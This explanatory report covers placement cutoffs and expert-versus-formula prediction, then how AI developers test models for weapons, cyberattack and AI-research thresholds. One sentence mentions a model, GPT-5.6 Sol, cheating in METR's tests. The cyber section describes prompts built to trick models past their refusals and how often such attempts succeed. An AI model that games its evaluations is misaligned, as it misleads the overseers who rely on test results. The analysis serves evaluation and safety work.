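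The formula let 80% of students go straight into college-level English, compared with 46% under the usual method. The gap was smaller in mathematics, at 43% compared with 37%, mainly because mathematics staff demanded a higher predicted chance of passing. After nine terms, or four and a half years, the formula group was about 2 percentage points more likely to have passed college-level English with at least a C. In mathematics there was no clear difference after the first term.

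Many students would have had the same placement under either method, so these averages greatly understate the effect on the others. The researchers knew how each method would have placed every student, so they could limit the comparison to students whom the two methods would have placed differently.

| Students for whom the methods disagreed | Took the college-level course within nine terms, test only | The same, with the formula | Effect of the formula on passing |
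|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, formula gave a higher placement | 54% | 69% | +8 points |
| English, formula gave a higher placement | 64% | 78% | +7 points |
| Mathematics, formula gave a lower placement | 78% | 62% | −5 points |
| English, formula gave a lower placement | 83% | 71% | −7 points |

These results are consistent with the small overall effects. In English, the formula moved 44% of students up and 7% down, which implies an average gain of about 2.6 points (0.44 × 7 − 0.07 × 7). In mathematics, it moved 16% up and 10% down, so the expected gain was under 1 point.

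The formula predicted success better than the test alone, but that doesn't seem to be why students benefited. If it were, students the formula placed in a remedial course should have gained from it, but they did worse than similar students who went straight into the college-level course. Litschwartz, Cullinan and Hill, in *College Course Placement Based on Multiple Measures Assessment*, found the same pattern when they combined this trial with one in Wisconsin and Minnesota, covering 29,999 students at 12 colleges. They concluded that the benefit came from letting more students into college-level courses, and that this held even for students with high-school averages below 3.0 out of 4.

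A college could therefore have gotten much of the benefit by lowering its test cutoff, which Litschwartz and colleagues suggest as one option. The trials support the claim that the old cutoffs were too high at least as much as they support using several measures, which is what they are often cited for. If an institution changes its cutoff and its way of combining scores at the same time, it can easily credit the wrong change for the results.

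The evidence for these outcomes is strong. A US federal review gave its highest rating to the trial's earlier results, reported in *Who Should Take College-Level Courses* (Barnett, Kopko and colleagues, 2020). But the benefits were modest. In New York, 21% of each group earned a credential, and the formula did not narrow the gaps between racial or income groups. If all the extra passes came from the extra enrolments, only about half of the additional students who took the course passed it. That pass rate may be acceptable when a student who fails loses one term, but it would not be if the students were treating hospital patients.

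### The case for tests, and for formulas

Admission tests provide useful information at some colleges. Dartmouth, Brown, Harvard and Caltech all stopped requiring the SAT or ACT, the main US college admission tests, during the pandemic and announced in 2024 that they would require them again. Dartmouth's researchers had found that scores predicted first-year grades better than high-school grades did, and that some disadvantaged applicants had withheld scores that would have helped them. A University of California faculty task force had found in 2020 that adding scores to grades improved predictions, but the university still dropped the tests.

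Community colleges have often found the reverse. Kopko and colleagues cite a study at California State University, a large public system, in which high-school grades were the best predictor of success in a first college-level mathematics course. These findings need not conflict. When almost every applicant to a college has excellent grades, a test with harder questions may distinguish between applicants where grades can't. These selective colleges also don't need a cutoff to benefit from test scores, because their admissions officers can consider the scores along with everything else.

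It is less clear that admissions officers should combine the evidence in their heads. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared experts' predictions with those of statistical formulas and found that the formulas usually did at least as well. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) distinguishes the two methods by how they combine data. In the clinical method a person thinks about the evidence and perhaps discusses it with colleagues, while in the mechanical method an equation or other fixed procedure produces the prediction. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes Meehl's later summary of 136 studies from many fields, no more than 5% of which favoured the clinicians.

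Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues tested this for hiring and admissions in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*. They combined 25 samples from 17 studies in which experts and formulas predicted the same outcome, excluding comparisons where the formula had information the experts lacked. The table gives the average correlation between prediction and outcome.

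| Outcome | Formula | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Promotion | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| College or graduate-school grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results, such as completing a degree | 0.47 | 0.46 |

If predictions and job performance follow bell curves, the formula's correlation of 0.44 is enough to pick the better of two randomly drawn applicants about 64.5% of the time, compared with about 59% for a correlation of 0.28. The formula still picks the wrong person in more than a third of pairs.

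The experts knew the jobs and often had more information than the formula used. Their main problem seems to be inconsistency. A manager may weight past achievements heavily for one applicant and the interview heavily for another, and these adjustments usually make predictions worse. An equation based on a judge's own average weights tends to predict better than the judge. Kuncel and colleagues conclude that people are good at collecting information but less good at combining it.

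Formulas do not always predict better than experts. When Kuncel and colleagues applied their strictest correction for formulas that fit one set of data too closely, the formulas' advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes, though the experts did not do better than the formulas. In one study of 38 students, faculty ratings had a correlation of 0.74 with later results, compared with 0.54 for the formula. A result from so few students could easily be due to chance, but the experts' other academic results in the table also come from only 161 students.

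Defenders of expert judgment often argue that only a person can notice when circumstances have changed. Kuncel and colleagues reply that they know of no evidence of this happening in hiring, where the qualities that make a good manager have stayed much the same for decades. Their reply is less convincing for AI, where models and tests change within months. A fixed formula could also leave out something nobody had thought of, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's tests.

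### Replacing a cutoff with a holistic review

In a holistic review, reviewers usually form an overall judgment of the whole person. This fixes the main fault of a single cutoff, which is that other evidence can't affect the result. But a department that drops its GRE minimum and relies on general impressions loses the consistency that makes formulas accurate. It could instead ask professors to rate each applicant's research, references and writing separately, then combine those ratings with grades and test scores using fixed weights. The weights can be rough. Kuncel and colleagues say experts can choose them when there is too little data to calculate them. Minimums should apply only to abilities that strength in other areas can't make up for.

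The department should also check whether any cutoffs remain in unofficial use. If it has not admitted anyone below a certain score for five years, despite having many such applicants, it probably has a cutoff, even if its website doesn't list one. Applicants can't challenge an unwritten cutoff the way they could a published minimum or formula.

A full review of everyone may not be necessary either. Morgan describes a state system that placed students with high essay scores into college-level writing and those with low scores into remedial courses. Only students just below the essay cutoff could qualify through a second, multiple-choice test. This puts the extra effort where measurement error is most likely to change the result, much as the Supreme Court required for IQ scores close to 70.

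Developers often make the final decision about an AI model holistically, as OpenAI did for Astra. They can't copy the most successful formulas, because the weights in those formulas are based on hundreds of known outcomes and there are very few catastrophes to learn from. They could still decide in advance how to combine their results, which would make it harder to explain away the most worrying one.

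Developers could adapt a rule that Wisconsin and Minnesota used. A student whose test score qualified her for a college-level course kept her place even if her other results were poor, so extra measures could only help her. Similarly, a developer could add safeguards to an AI model if any one of several tests indicated danger, even if the other results were reassuring. This would cause more false alarms. If five independent tests each wrongly flagged 5% of safe models, the developer would restrict about 23% of safe models.

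## Testing for help with biological and chemical weapons

Someone who wants to attack people with a biological or chemical weapon has to plan the attack, acquire materials, do the laboratory work and deliver the weapon. Getting stuck at any stage usually ends the attempt. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the process as demanding in knowledge and skill, prone to failure and often limited by "bottleneck steps". Developers have to rely on proxy tests, which cover parts of the ability or harmless versions of it.

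### How developers test the parts

Question sets are the cheapest method. LAB-Bench, a public benchmark from the research organisation FutureHouse, has questions about laboratory protocols, scientific figures and DNA sequences, and includes human scores for comparison. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio helped to develop, is closer to practical work. Its questions combine text with images and cover troubleshooting that virologists do in the laboratory. Human experts averaged 22.1% on the hardest version, in which test-takers get credit for a question only if they select every correct answer and no incorrect one.

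In an agent task, the model has software tools and must complete a long assignment, such as designing a workflow and writing its protocols. In one form of red teaming, developers also pay biosecurity experts to question a model for several days and judge how much it would help an attacker.

None of these methods measures uplift, the developers' term for how much better a person does with the model. To measure it, researchers give one group of people internet access, give another group an AI model as well, and compare the results. These trials were rare in mid-2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covered seven developers and listed a trial for only one, Anthropic.

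Many of these tests focus on a suspected bottleneck. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) gives the example of experts who believe novices fail because they lack laboratory skills. A developer can then test whether a model can supply those skills. If it can't, the developer can treat the risk as low even if the model is good at other stages. However, the experts may have picked the wrong bottleneck. For instance, a model that is bad at thinking of new weapons might still help an attacker in a way nobody tested. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that an attacker could combine two models that each supply what the other lacks.

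### Rule-out tests and saturation

A rule-out test is so much easier than the dangerous task that failing it is strong evidence that a model hasn't reached the threshold. Passing is only weak evidence that the model has reached it, just as most people who can swim one length of a pool couldn't swim the English Channel. In its system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic put most of its tests in this category. It contrasted them with rule-in tests, which are meant to show that a model has crossed a threshold. Those are harder to run because they typically involve uplift trials.

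Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has crossed a threshold, and that a model above the threshold would pass the test 99% of the time. The value of the test then depends on how often a model below the threshold would also pass.

| | 20% of models below the threshold pass | 98% of models below the threshold pass |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a crossing if the model fails | 0.1% | 5% |
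| Chance of a crossing if the model passes | 35% | 10% |
| Share of all models that fail | 72% | 2% |

The test clears almost three-quarters of models at very little risk when 20% pass, but almost none when 98% pass. In the second case, a pass leaves the developer's estimate unchanged at 10%, and researchers call the test saturated. The developer has then lost a way of showing that its models aren't dangerous, although saturation isn't evidence that they are. It must find a harder test, run an uplift trial or add safeguards without knowing whether the model needs them.

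A model may also fail a test only because its developer trained it to refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic therefore uses a "helpful-only" version, which lacks those safeguards, when it has one.

### The decision on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as its first model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards than before. The threshold for ASL-3 was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Anthropic measured this help against what people could achieve with the tools of 2023. It ran its own tests only for biology and relied on government partners for the other weapons.

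| Test | Anthropic's line | Claude Opus 4's result |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial: people write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon | Acceptable risk up to 2.8 times the control group's score; significant extra risk from 5 times | 2.53 times: just below the lower line |
| Expert red teaming over three days | None; the experts gave an overall judgment | Substantially increased risk at some stages, but critical errors remained |
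| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules the threshold out; above 80% rules it in | 83%: above the upper line |
| Long virology task 2 | The same | 72%: between the lines |
| VCT | The experts' average of 22.1% | Above the line, but so was an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
| Knowledge of biological weapons | Match or beat experts on more than 80% of 33 questions | Beat them on 17 questions (52%): below the line |
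| Designing DNA that gets past suppliers' safety screening | A workable design that evades several screening methods, for at least one pathogen | No design was both workable and evasive: below the line |
| Four parts of LAB-Bench | Match or beat humans on all four | Did so on three: below the line |

Opus 4 scored below the threshold on four tests, but some of these results were weak evidence. Anthropic considered the grading of the knowledge questions unreliable, and two older Claude models had each scored 18, one more than Opus 4. Anthropic also ran LAB-Bench without giving the model search or biology software, and it might have scored higher with them.

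The uplift trial was the closest of these tests to the threshold, because the threshold concerns help given to people. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group averaged 25%, the group with the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 42%, and the group with Opus 4 63%. The uplift, or the ratio of a group's average to the internet group's, was therefore about 1.7 for Sonnet 4 and 2.5 for Opus 4.

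All the participants made critical errors, so the 63% score mostly reflects partial credit and is not the probability that the plans would work.

The ratio is also sensitive to how well the control group did. If that group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the uplift would have been 2.9, which is over the lower line. Anthropic reports both averages with a margin of 13 points. If that margin is the spread between individuals, which is the most favourable interpretation, and each group had nine people, the 95% interval for the uplift is about 1.8 to 3.6. The true uplift would then have roughly a 30% chance of being above 2.8, if all values were equally likely beforehand.

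No model could have reached the upper line of 5, because the control group scored 25% and even perfect plans would have produced an uplift of only 100 / 25 = 4. Anthropic's alternative criterion was a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If this means the difference between the two groups' scores, it was also out of reach, because the difference could not exceed 0.75. In that case the trial could show that a model had not crossed the threshold, but could never show that it had.

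Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 was below the level that Anthropic's analysis associated with acceptable risk, yet Anthropic said it was too close to rule out the need for ASL-3. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that a model needs the stronger safeguards if it reaches a threshold or if Anthropic has not yet determined that it is "sufficiently far below" one. This rule makes sense when missing a crossing is much worse than a false alarm. In that case, a 30% chance of a crossing would be more than enough to justify the safeguards.

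However, it also means that the line Anthropic actually used was below 2.8. Sonnet 4, with an uplift of 1.7, kept the ordinary safeguards. If the trial alone decided both cases, the line must have been somewhere between 1.7 and 2.53. Similarly, a nursing board that failed candidates for passing too narrowly would have a higher pass mark than the one it published. Anthropic could have avoided this by subtracting a margin for error from 2.8 in advance and publishing the result as its line.

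Anthropic had other reasons for the decision besides the tests. After its previous model, it had decided to put stronger safeguards on its next most advanced model even if it had not determined that they were necessary, because it wanted to have them ready early and improve them through use. Some outside testers also reported that Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested.

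The new safeguards included classifiers, AI models that check requests and answers and block a narrow range of dangerous material. They also included more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifiers might sometimes block legitimate questions, and said it might remove the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

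OpenAI took a similar precaution two months later, in July 2025, when it began to treat its most capable models as High in biology and chemistry without proof that they met the threshold.

### CB-1 and CB-2 in 2026

Anthropic calls its current threshold for known chemical and biological weapons CB-1, and the one for novel weapons CB-2. CB-1 is worded similarly to the old ASL-3 threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, gives the model's results on three kinds of automated test for CB-1.

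| Test | Result that Anthropic considers notable | Claude Mythos 5.1's result |
|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | Above 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Long virology task 2 | Above 0.80 | 0.87 |
| VCT | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
| Getting DNA designs past screening | All five criteria for all ten pathogens, with at least one method | All five criteria for one pathogen |

Mythos 5.1 scored more than two and a half times the experts' average on the VCT, so that test can no longer rule anything out. The first virology task seems no more useful, because Opus 4 scored 0.83 on it in May 2025 and the test gives no sign of 15 months of progress, although Anthropic may have scored the two models differently. Small differences on the VCT also mean little. Claude Mythos 5 outscored Claude Opus 5 by 0.59 to 0.55 on an updated version of the test, but Opus 5 led by 0.59 to 0.56 on the old version.

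The DNA test is the only one of these that Mythos 5.1 did not pass, and its threshold has changed. In 2025, success with a single pathogen could reach the threshold, but in 2026 even the lower of the two levels of concern requires success with all ten. The grading criteria have also changed, so it isn't clear that Mythos 5.1's one success would have counted in 2025. Anthropic plans to retire the test because it doubts that the scores show whether a design would work biologically.

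Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5.1 may have crossed CB-1 and applies the corresponding safeguards. It did the same for Claude Opus 5 in July and later for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Anthropic says it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed the threshold once the safeguards are in place. This is sensible for the release decision, because the answer would not change it. But it gives the public less information about how dangerous the model would be if someone stole it or got around the safeguards.

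The difficult question is now whether models reach CB-2, the threshold that concerns replacing scarce experts. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the system card for Mythos 5.1's predecessor, placed that model below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Anthropic also placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, again with some uncertainty.

Much of the evidence comes from people who worked with the model. Experts rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biology experts' median rating was 2, which meant the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemistry experts thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but another gave it 0. No expert has yet given a model a 4.

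Another exercise tested whether the model could make up for missing expertise on a beneficial task. Five PhD biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI models, had 16 hours to plan how to defend a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Two teams included a specialist in plant disease, and three had a general microbiologist. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. The best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

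This suggests that the model can replace some expertise. Anthropic accepts that the generalists largely closed the gap, but says the specialists still noticed technical problems that the model missed. Five teams are too few to show how large the specialists' advantage is. CB-2 also sets a higher standard than this exercise, because it refers to one of a small number of world-leading specialists rather than anyone with a PhD in the right field.

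Anthropic places Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 mainly because the model has few original ideas, shows poor strategic judgment, misjudges its own accuracy and makes mistakes that only an expert would catch. Anthropic still restricts access to some advanced biology, as it did for Mythos 5. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment of the public evidence, notes that the verdict depends heavily on tests that need a lot of human work. These tests are slow, and a handful of experts can disagree as widely as the three chemists did. But unlike the automated tests for CB-1, they haven't saturated.

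### Novices in a laboratory

Nearly all of this evidence consists of written answers, plans and designs, but the thresholds concern what people could actually do. A few weeks after the Opus 4 decision, Ho and Berg (2025) asked in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* whether such tests are a good measure of the risk that amateurs will develop biological weapons.

The best evidence on this comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues' *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In the summer of 2025, they recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, without safety classifiers.

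The participants used a harmless virus to attempt five tasks that together resemble the way scientists produce a virus from its genetic sequence. Three of the tasks formed the core series: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks. They had a goal, a fully equipped laboratory and a list of materials that included some they didn't need.

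Four people with AI models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five people without them (6.6%). This difference means almost nothing, because one more success in the AI group would have made the two rates nearly equal.

The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. A gap that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider and statistically significant.

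Hong and colleagues then combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that access to AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore make success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely. The researchers put the chance of any benefit at about 85%. Multiplying 1.42 across the three tasks in the core sequence would give an uplift of 2.9, but their direct estimate for the sequence was 1.32. The direct estimate is probably lower because the same capable people tend to succeed at several tasks, with or without AI.

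Counting only the people who finished also misses partial progress. The researchers divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed the step. This could matter for an attacker with more than eight weeks, although someone who gets further may still never finish.

The trial is fairly good evidence against a very large effect and weak evidence against a moderate one. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but both were far lower. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance if AI tripled them.

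Even so, the results are evidence against the idea that a model with a high VCT score can turn a novice into a virologist. The models gave participants useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often recommended the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Novices may not recognise such mistakes or know what to ask next. Anthropic's testers similarly noticed that Mythos 5.1's errors tended to go uncorrected when the user did not know enough to challenge them. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos can show techniques that are hard to describe.

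The trial also shows that experts can misjudge a bottleneck. Researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it alone. The other two core tasks were much harder than the researchers had expected. A developer that chose its bottleneck tests based on expert opinion might have focused on the wrong skill.

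These results make it somewhat more likely that the safeguards for Opus 4 were a false alarm. They do not prove it, since the threshold also covers groups, who could share the work, and people who would practise for longer or use the models more skilfully than the participants did. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. But the trial left out some obstacles that an attacker would face, such as acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory. Even if the safeguards were a false alarm, the decision to apply them could have been right, because Anthropic had to make it before anyone had run a trial like this.

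The Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. The researchers reduced the risk of bias by registering their main outcome in advance and judging samples without knowing which group they came from. However, they lowered the pass mark for producing the virus after the trial ended, but before they knew who had used AI.

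The results provide little evidence about CB-2, which concerns expert teams, or about the models of 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against treating them as an estimate of the worst case. Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with newer models. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, researchers would need roughly 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as in this trial, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. They would also have to work quickly to keep up with AI releases. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models during the eight weeks of the 2025 trial, and the results appeared six months after it ended.

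## Testing for cyberattack ability and automated AI research

Tests of cyberattack ability can come much closer to the dangerous task than tests in biology can. Testers can build a harmless copy of a company's network and let a model try to take it over, but nobody can safely let a model attempt a whole biological attack. Automated AI research is the hardest of the three to test, because Anthropic's threshold partly concerns the overall pace of AI progress.

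### Short puzzles and a 32-step attack

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023. Many of its tests are capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model must find a weakness in a small system and retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete the expert-level puzzles before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded at them 73% of the time.

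Each puzzle tests a single skill, whereas a real attack can require dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that it estimates would take a person 20 hours. It let the strongest models use up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in each attempt.

Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and Mythos Preview an average of 22. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish the simulation, in 3 of its 10 attempts. The AI Security Institute later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The newer version also completed a second simulation that the earlier version had never finished, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts.

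A model that does better on the puzzles may not do better on the network attack. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on a range of puzzles but finished the network attack in only 2 of 10 attempts. AISI's later post reports that GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the first version of Mythos Preview, so the difference between the two models on the network may have been due to chance.

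The puzzles are also close to saturation. AISI's suite has only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt under the same limit, and did so on the sixth once AISI removed it. AISI keeps the limit partly because success rates without it would be too high to estimate how long a task the models can handle.

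### How a small gain per step changes the result

Suppose that all 32 steps are equally hard, that success at one doesn't affect the next, and that a model gets one try at each. If p is its chance of completing a step, its chance of finishing is p³². A model that finishes 3 times in 10 then has

p = 0.3^(1/32) ≈ 0.963

and one that finishes 6 times in 10 has p = 0.6^(1/32) ≈ 0.984.

| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
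|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 96.3% (first version of Mythos Preview) | 30% |
| 98.4% (newer version) | 60% |
| 99.5% | 85% |

A gain of about two percentage points per step is enough to double the chance of finishing. If a developer had set its cutoff at finishing half the time, the first version would have been below it and the second above it. AISI notes that its estimates can change meaningfully with later versions of the same model. A developer that tests an early version and releases a later one could therefore fail to notice that the model has crossed the cutoff, even if the test is good.

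With only ten attempts per version, however, the 95% interval for the chance of finishing is about 7% to 65% for the first version and 26% to 88% for the second. Two equally capable versions would differ by at least three successes about a quarter of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower makes it more likely that the improvement was real.

The assumption of equal steps also fits the results poorly. A model with a 96.3% chance of success at every step would complete about 18 steps on average, but Mythos Preview completed 22. Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps would imply a 95.3% chance per step. At that rate it should have finished about two attempts in ten, but it finished none. The most likely explanation is that the early steps are easier, so models get a long way before they get stuck. If so, a small improvement at a few hard steps could matter more than a general improvement.

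The reliability per step also depends on how the testers divide up the attack. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the same 32 steps as nine milestones. With nine milestones, the two versions of Mythos Preview would have reliabilities of 87% and 94% instead of 96% and 98%. A developer setting a threshold for reliability per step would therefore need to define a step. Puzzle scores could not replace this measure. If a puzzle were as hard as a step, a model that solves 73% of puzzles would finish the network about once in 24,000 attempts.

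The danger of a 30% success rate depends on whether an attacker can try again. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 30% of the time has an 83% chance of at least one success in five tries, and a model that succeeds 60% of the time has an 84% chance in two. If an attacker can fail without penalty, the difference between the two models is mainly one of time and money, but it matters much more if a failed attempt alerts the defenders.

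AISI's network has no active defenders, and models start with access to it and face no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access, and said it could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones. AISI plans to add defences to future simulations.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

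A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattack if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many "hardened" (strongly protected) critical systems, and develop working exploits for them, without human intervention. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish when given only a broad goal.

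On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out this level for Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* pointed out that the assessment was still preliminary. OpenAI designated Astra Critical on 1 September, after further tests, and published much of the evidence two days later in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The table compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had classified as High.

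| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox Bench: 22 challenges modelled on software in OpenAI's internal systems | 1 solved | 10 solved |
| SRE-Bench: working out what a program does without its source code, with four tries | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| FrontierCyber: 226 challenges on real software and hardware | 34 solved | 86 solved |
| CyScenarioBench: ten long attack tasks, solved at least once | 6 solved | 9 solved |

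The security company Irregular ran the last two tests, and OpenAI ran the others. On CyScenarioBench, Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts on average, up from 27% for Sol. Astra's result of 9 out of 10 is therefore a better guide to what a patient attacker could achieve than to how reliable the model is.

Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI thought the result might be inflated. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw but succeeded by using a different one from its training data. OpenAI then built a version of the test with 20 serious flaws that researchers had disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

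These scores show that Astra was much more capable than Sol, but not that it had reached Critical capability. For most biology tests, the same system card gives a reference score, such as 31% on a virology test, roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile scores. It gives none for cyber tests. OpenAI had also retired the two tests it used to identify High capability, because its models had saturated them.

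The evidence closest to the definition came from OpenAI's own security experts, who had Astra attack widely used software in a laboratory. They gave it a goal, the source code and standard tools, and supervised it only for safety and to check its results. After 29 hours, Astra had found several unknown flaws in a web browser and combined them into a working attack. The experts then realised that this copy of the browser lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra also broke through the protections of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

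This evidence was probably the main reason the verdict changed from "cannot rule out" to Critical. A working attack on a real, up-to-date browser can't come from a memorised answer or a faulty question. But OpenAI already had some expert assessments by 7 August, and its posts don't date the individual tests, so it is hard to tell which result led to the change.

The rest of the verdict depended on judgment, mostly about what the words in the definition mean. The first condition requires "many" critical systems, but OpenAI describes successful attacks on one browser and one operating system. Someone had to decide that success on these two would carry over to others, and that asking Astra to adapt its attack was not "human intervention". OpenAI withheld the products' names to protect systems whose owners may not have fixed the flaws yet. This is a good reason, but without the names outsiders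 can't judge how typical the targets were.

Irregular's results show how much depends on the meaning of "hardened". In its tests, Astra broke into browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The two groups may have used different targets, given the model different amounts of time or defined "hardened" differently. A company that wanted to keep Astra's rating below Critical could have cited Irregular's findings and still followed the written definition.

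OpenAI's choice was still reasonable, because failing to notice that a model has crossed the threshold would probably do far more harm than a false alarm, and the browser attack alone suggests a substantial chance that Astra was Critical.

### Release with restricted functions

OpenAI released Astra despite its Critical designation. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), dated 3 September, described Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed and its first to reach Critical. OpenAI's leadership had decided, on the recommendation of its Safety Advisory Group, that the safeguards were sufficient.

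OpenAI at first limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers and planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, a version of Astra for defensive security work. According to the system card, the ordinary version completed 2.4% of the tasks in which users asked for a demonstration that a flaw was exploitable, while Daybreak Blue completed 92%. On a separate test of arbitrary cyber requests, even Daybreak Blue fully completed only 3.5%.

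A licensing board must either license a borderline candidate or refuse, but a developer can offer the same model with different limits to different users. This reduces the harm from a false alarm, because defenders can still get most of what they need. However, Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might mistakenly block legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

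The restrictions also depend on how reliably the model refuses. On prompts designed to trick models into helping with forbidden cyber tasks, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for Sol. That is a large improvement, but if the attempts were independent, someone who tried ten different prompts would have about a 59% chance of getting past the model at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). OpenAI relies on other safeguards, such as classifiers and account bans, to catch those attempts.

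### Why a doubling of AI progress is hard to measure

Astra did not even reach OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has two parts. The first is whether a model could replace Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost. The second is whether AI has plausibly helped double the pace of progress for a sustained period, which is difficult to measure even with full access to a company's records.

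One difficulty is that helping researchers is not the same as speeding up research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code. This is an example of Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share f of the work s times as fast, the whole process becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

times as fast. Suppose that writing code takes half of the time in a research project. If AI makes that half ten times as fast, the project goes only 1 / (0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 1.8 times as fast. Even if the code appeared instantly, the project would be only twice as fast.

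Progress also depends on computing power, which automated researchers can't quickly increase. In the earlier example of Anthropic's threshold, computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined 9-fold gain. Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one, a gain of 9 × 9 = 81-fold. If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms must improve 81 / 3 = 27-fold. That is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3), so research on algorithms would have to go three times as fast to double overall progress.

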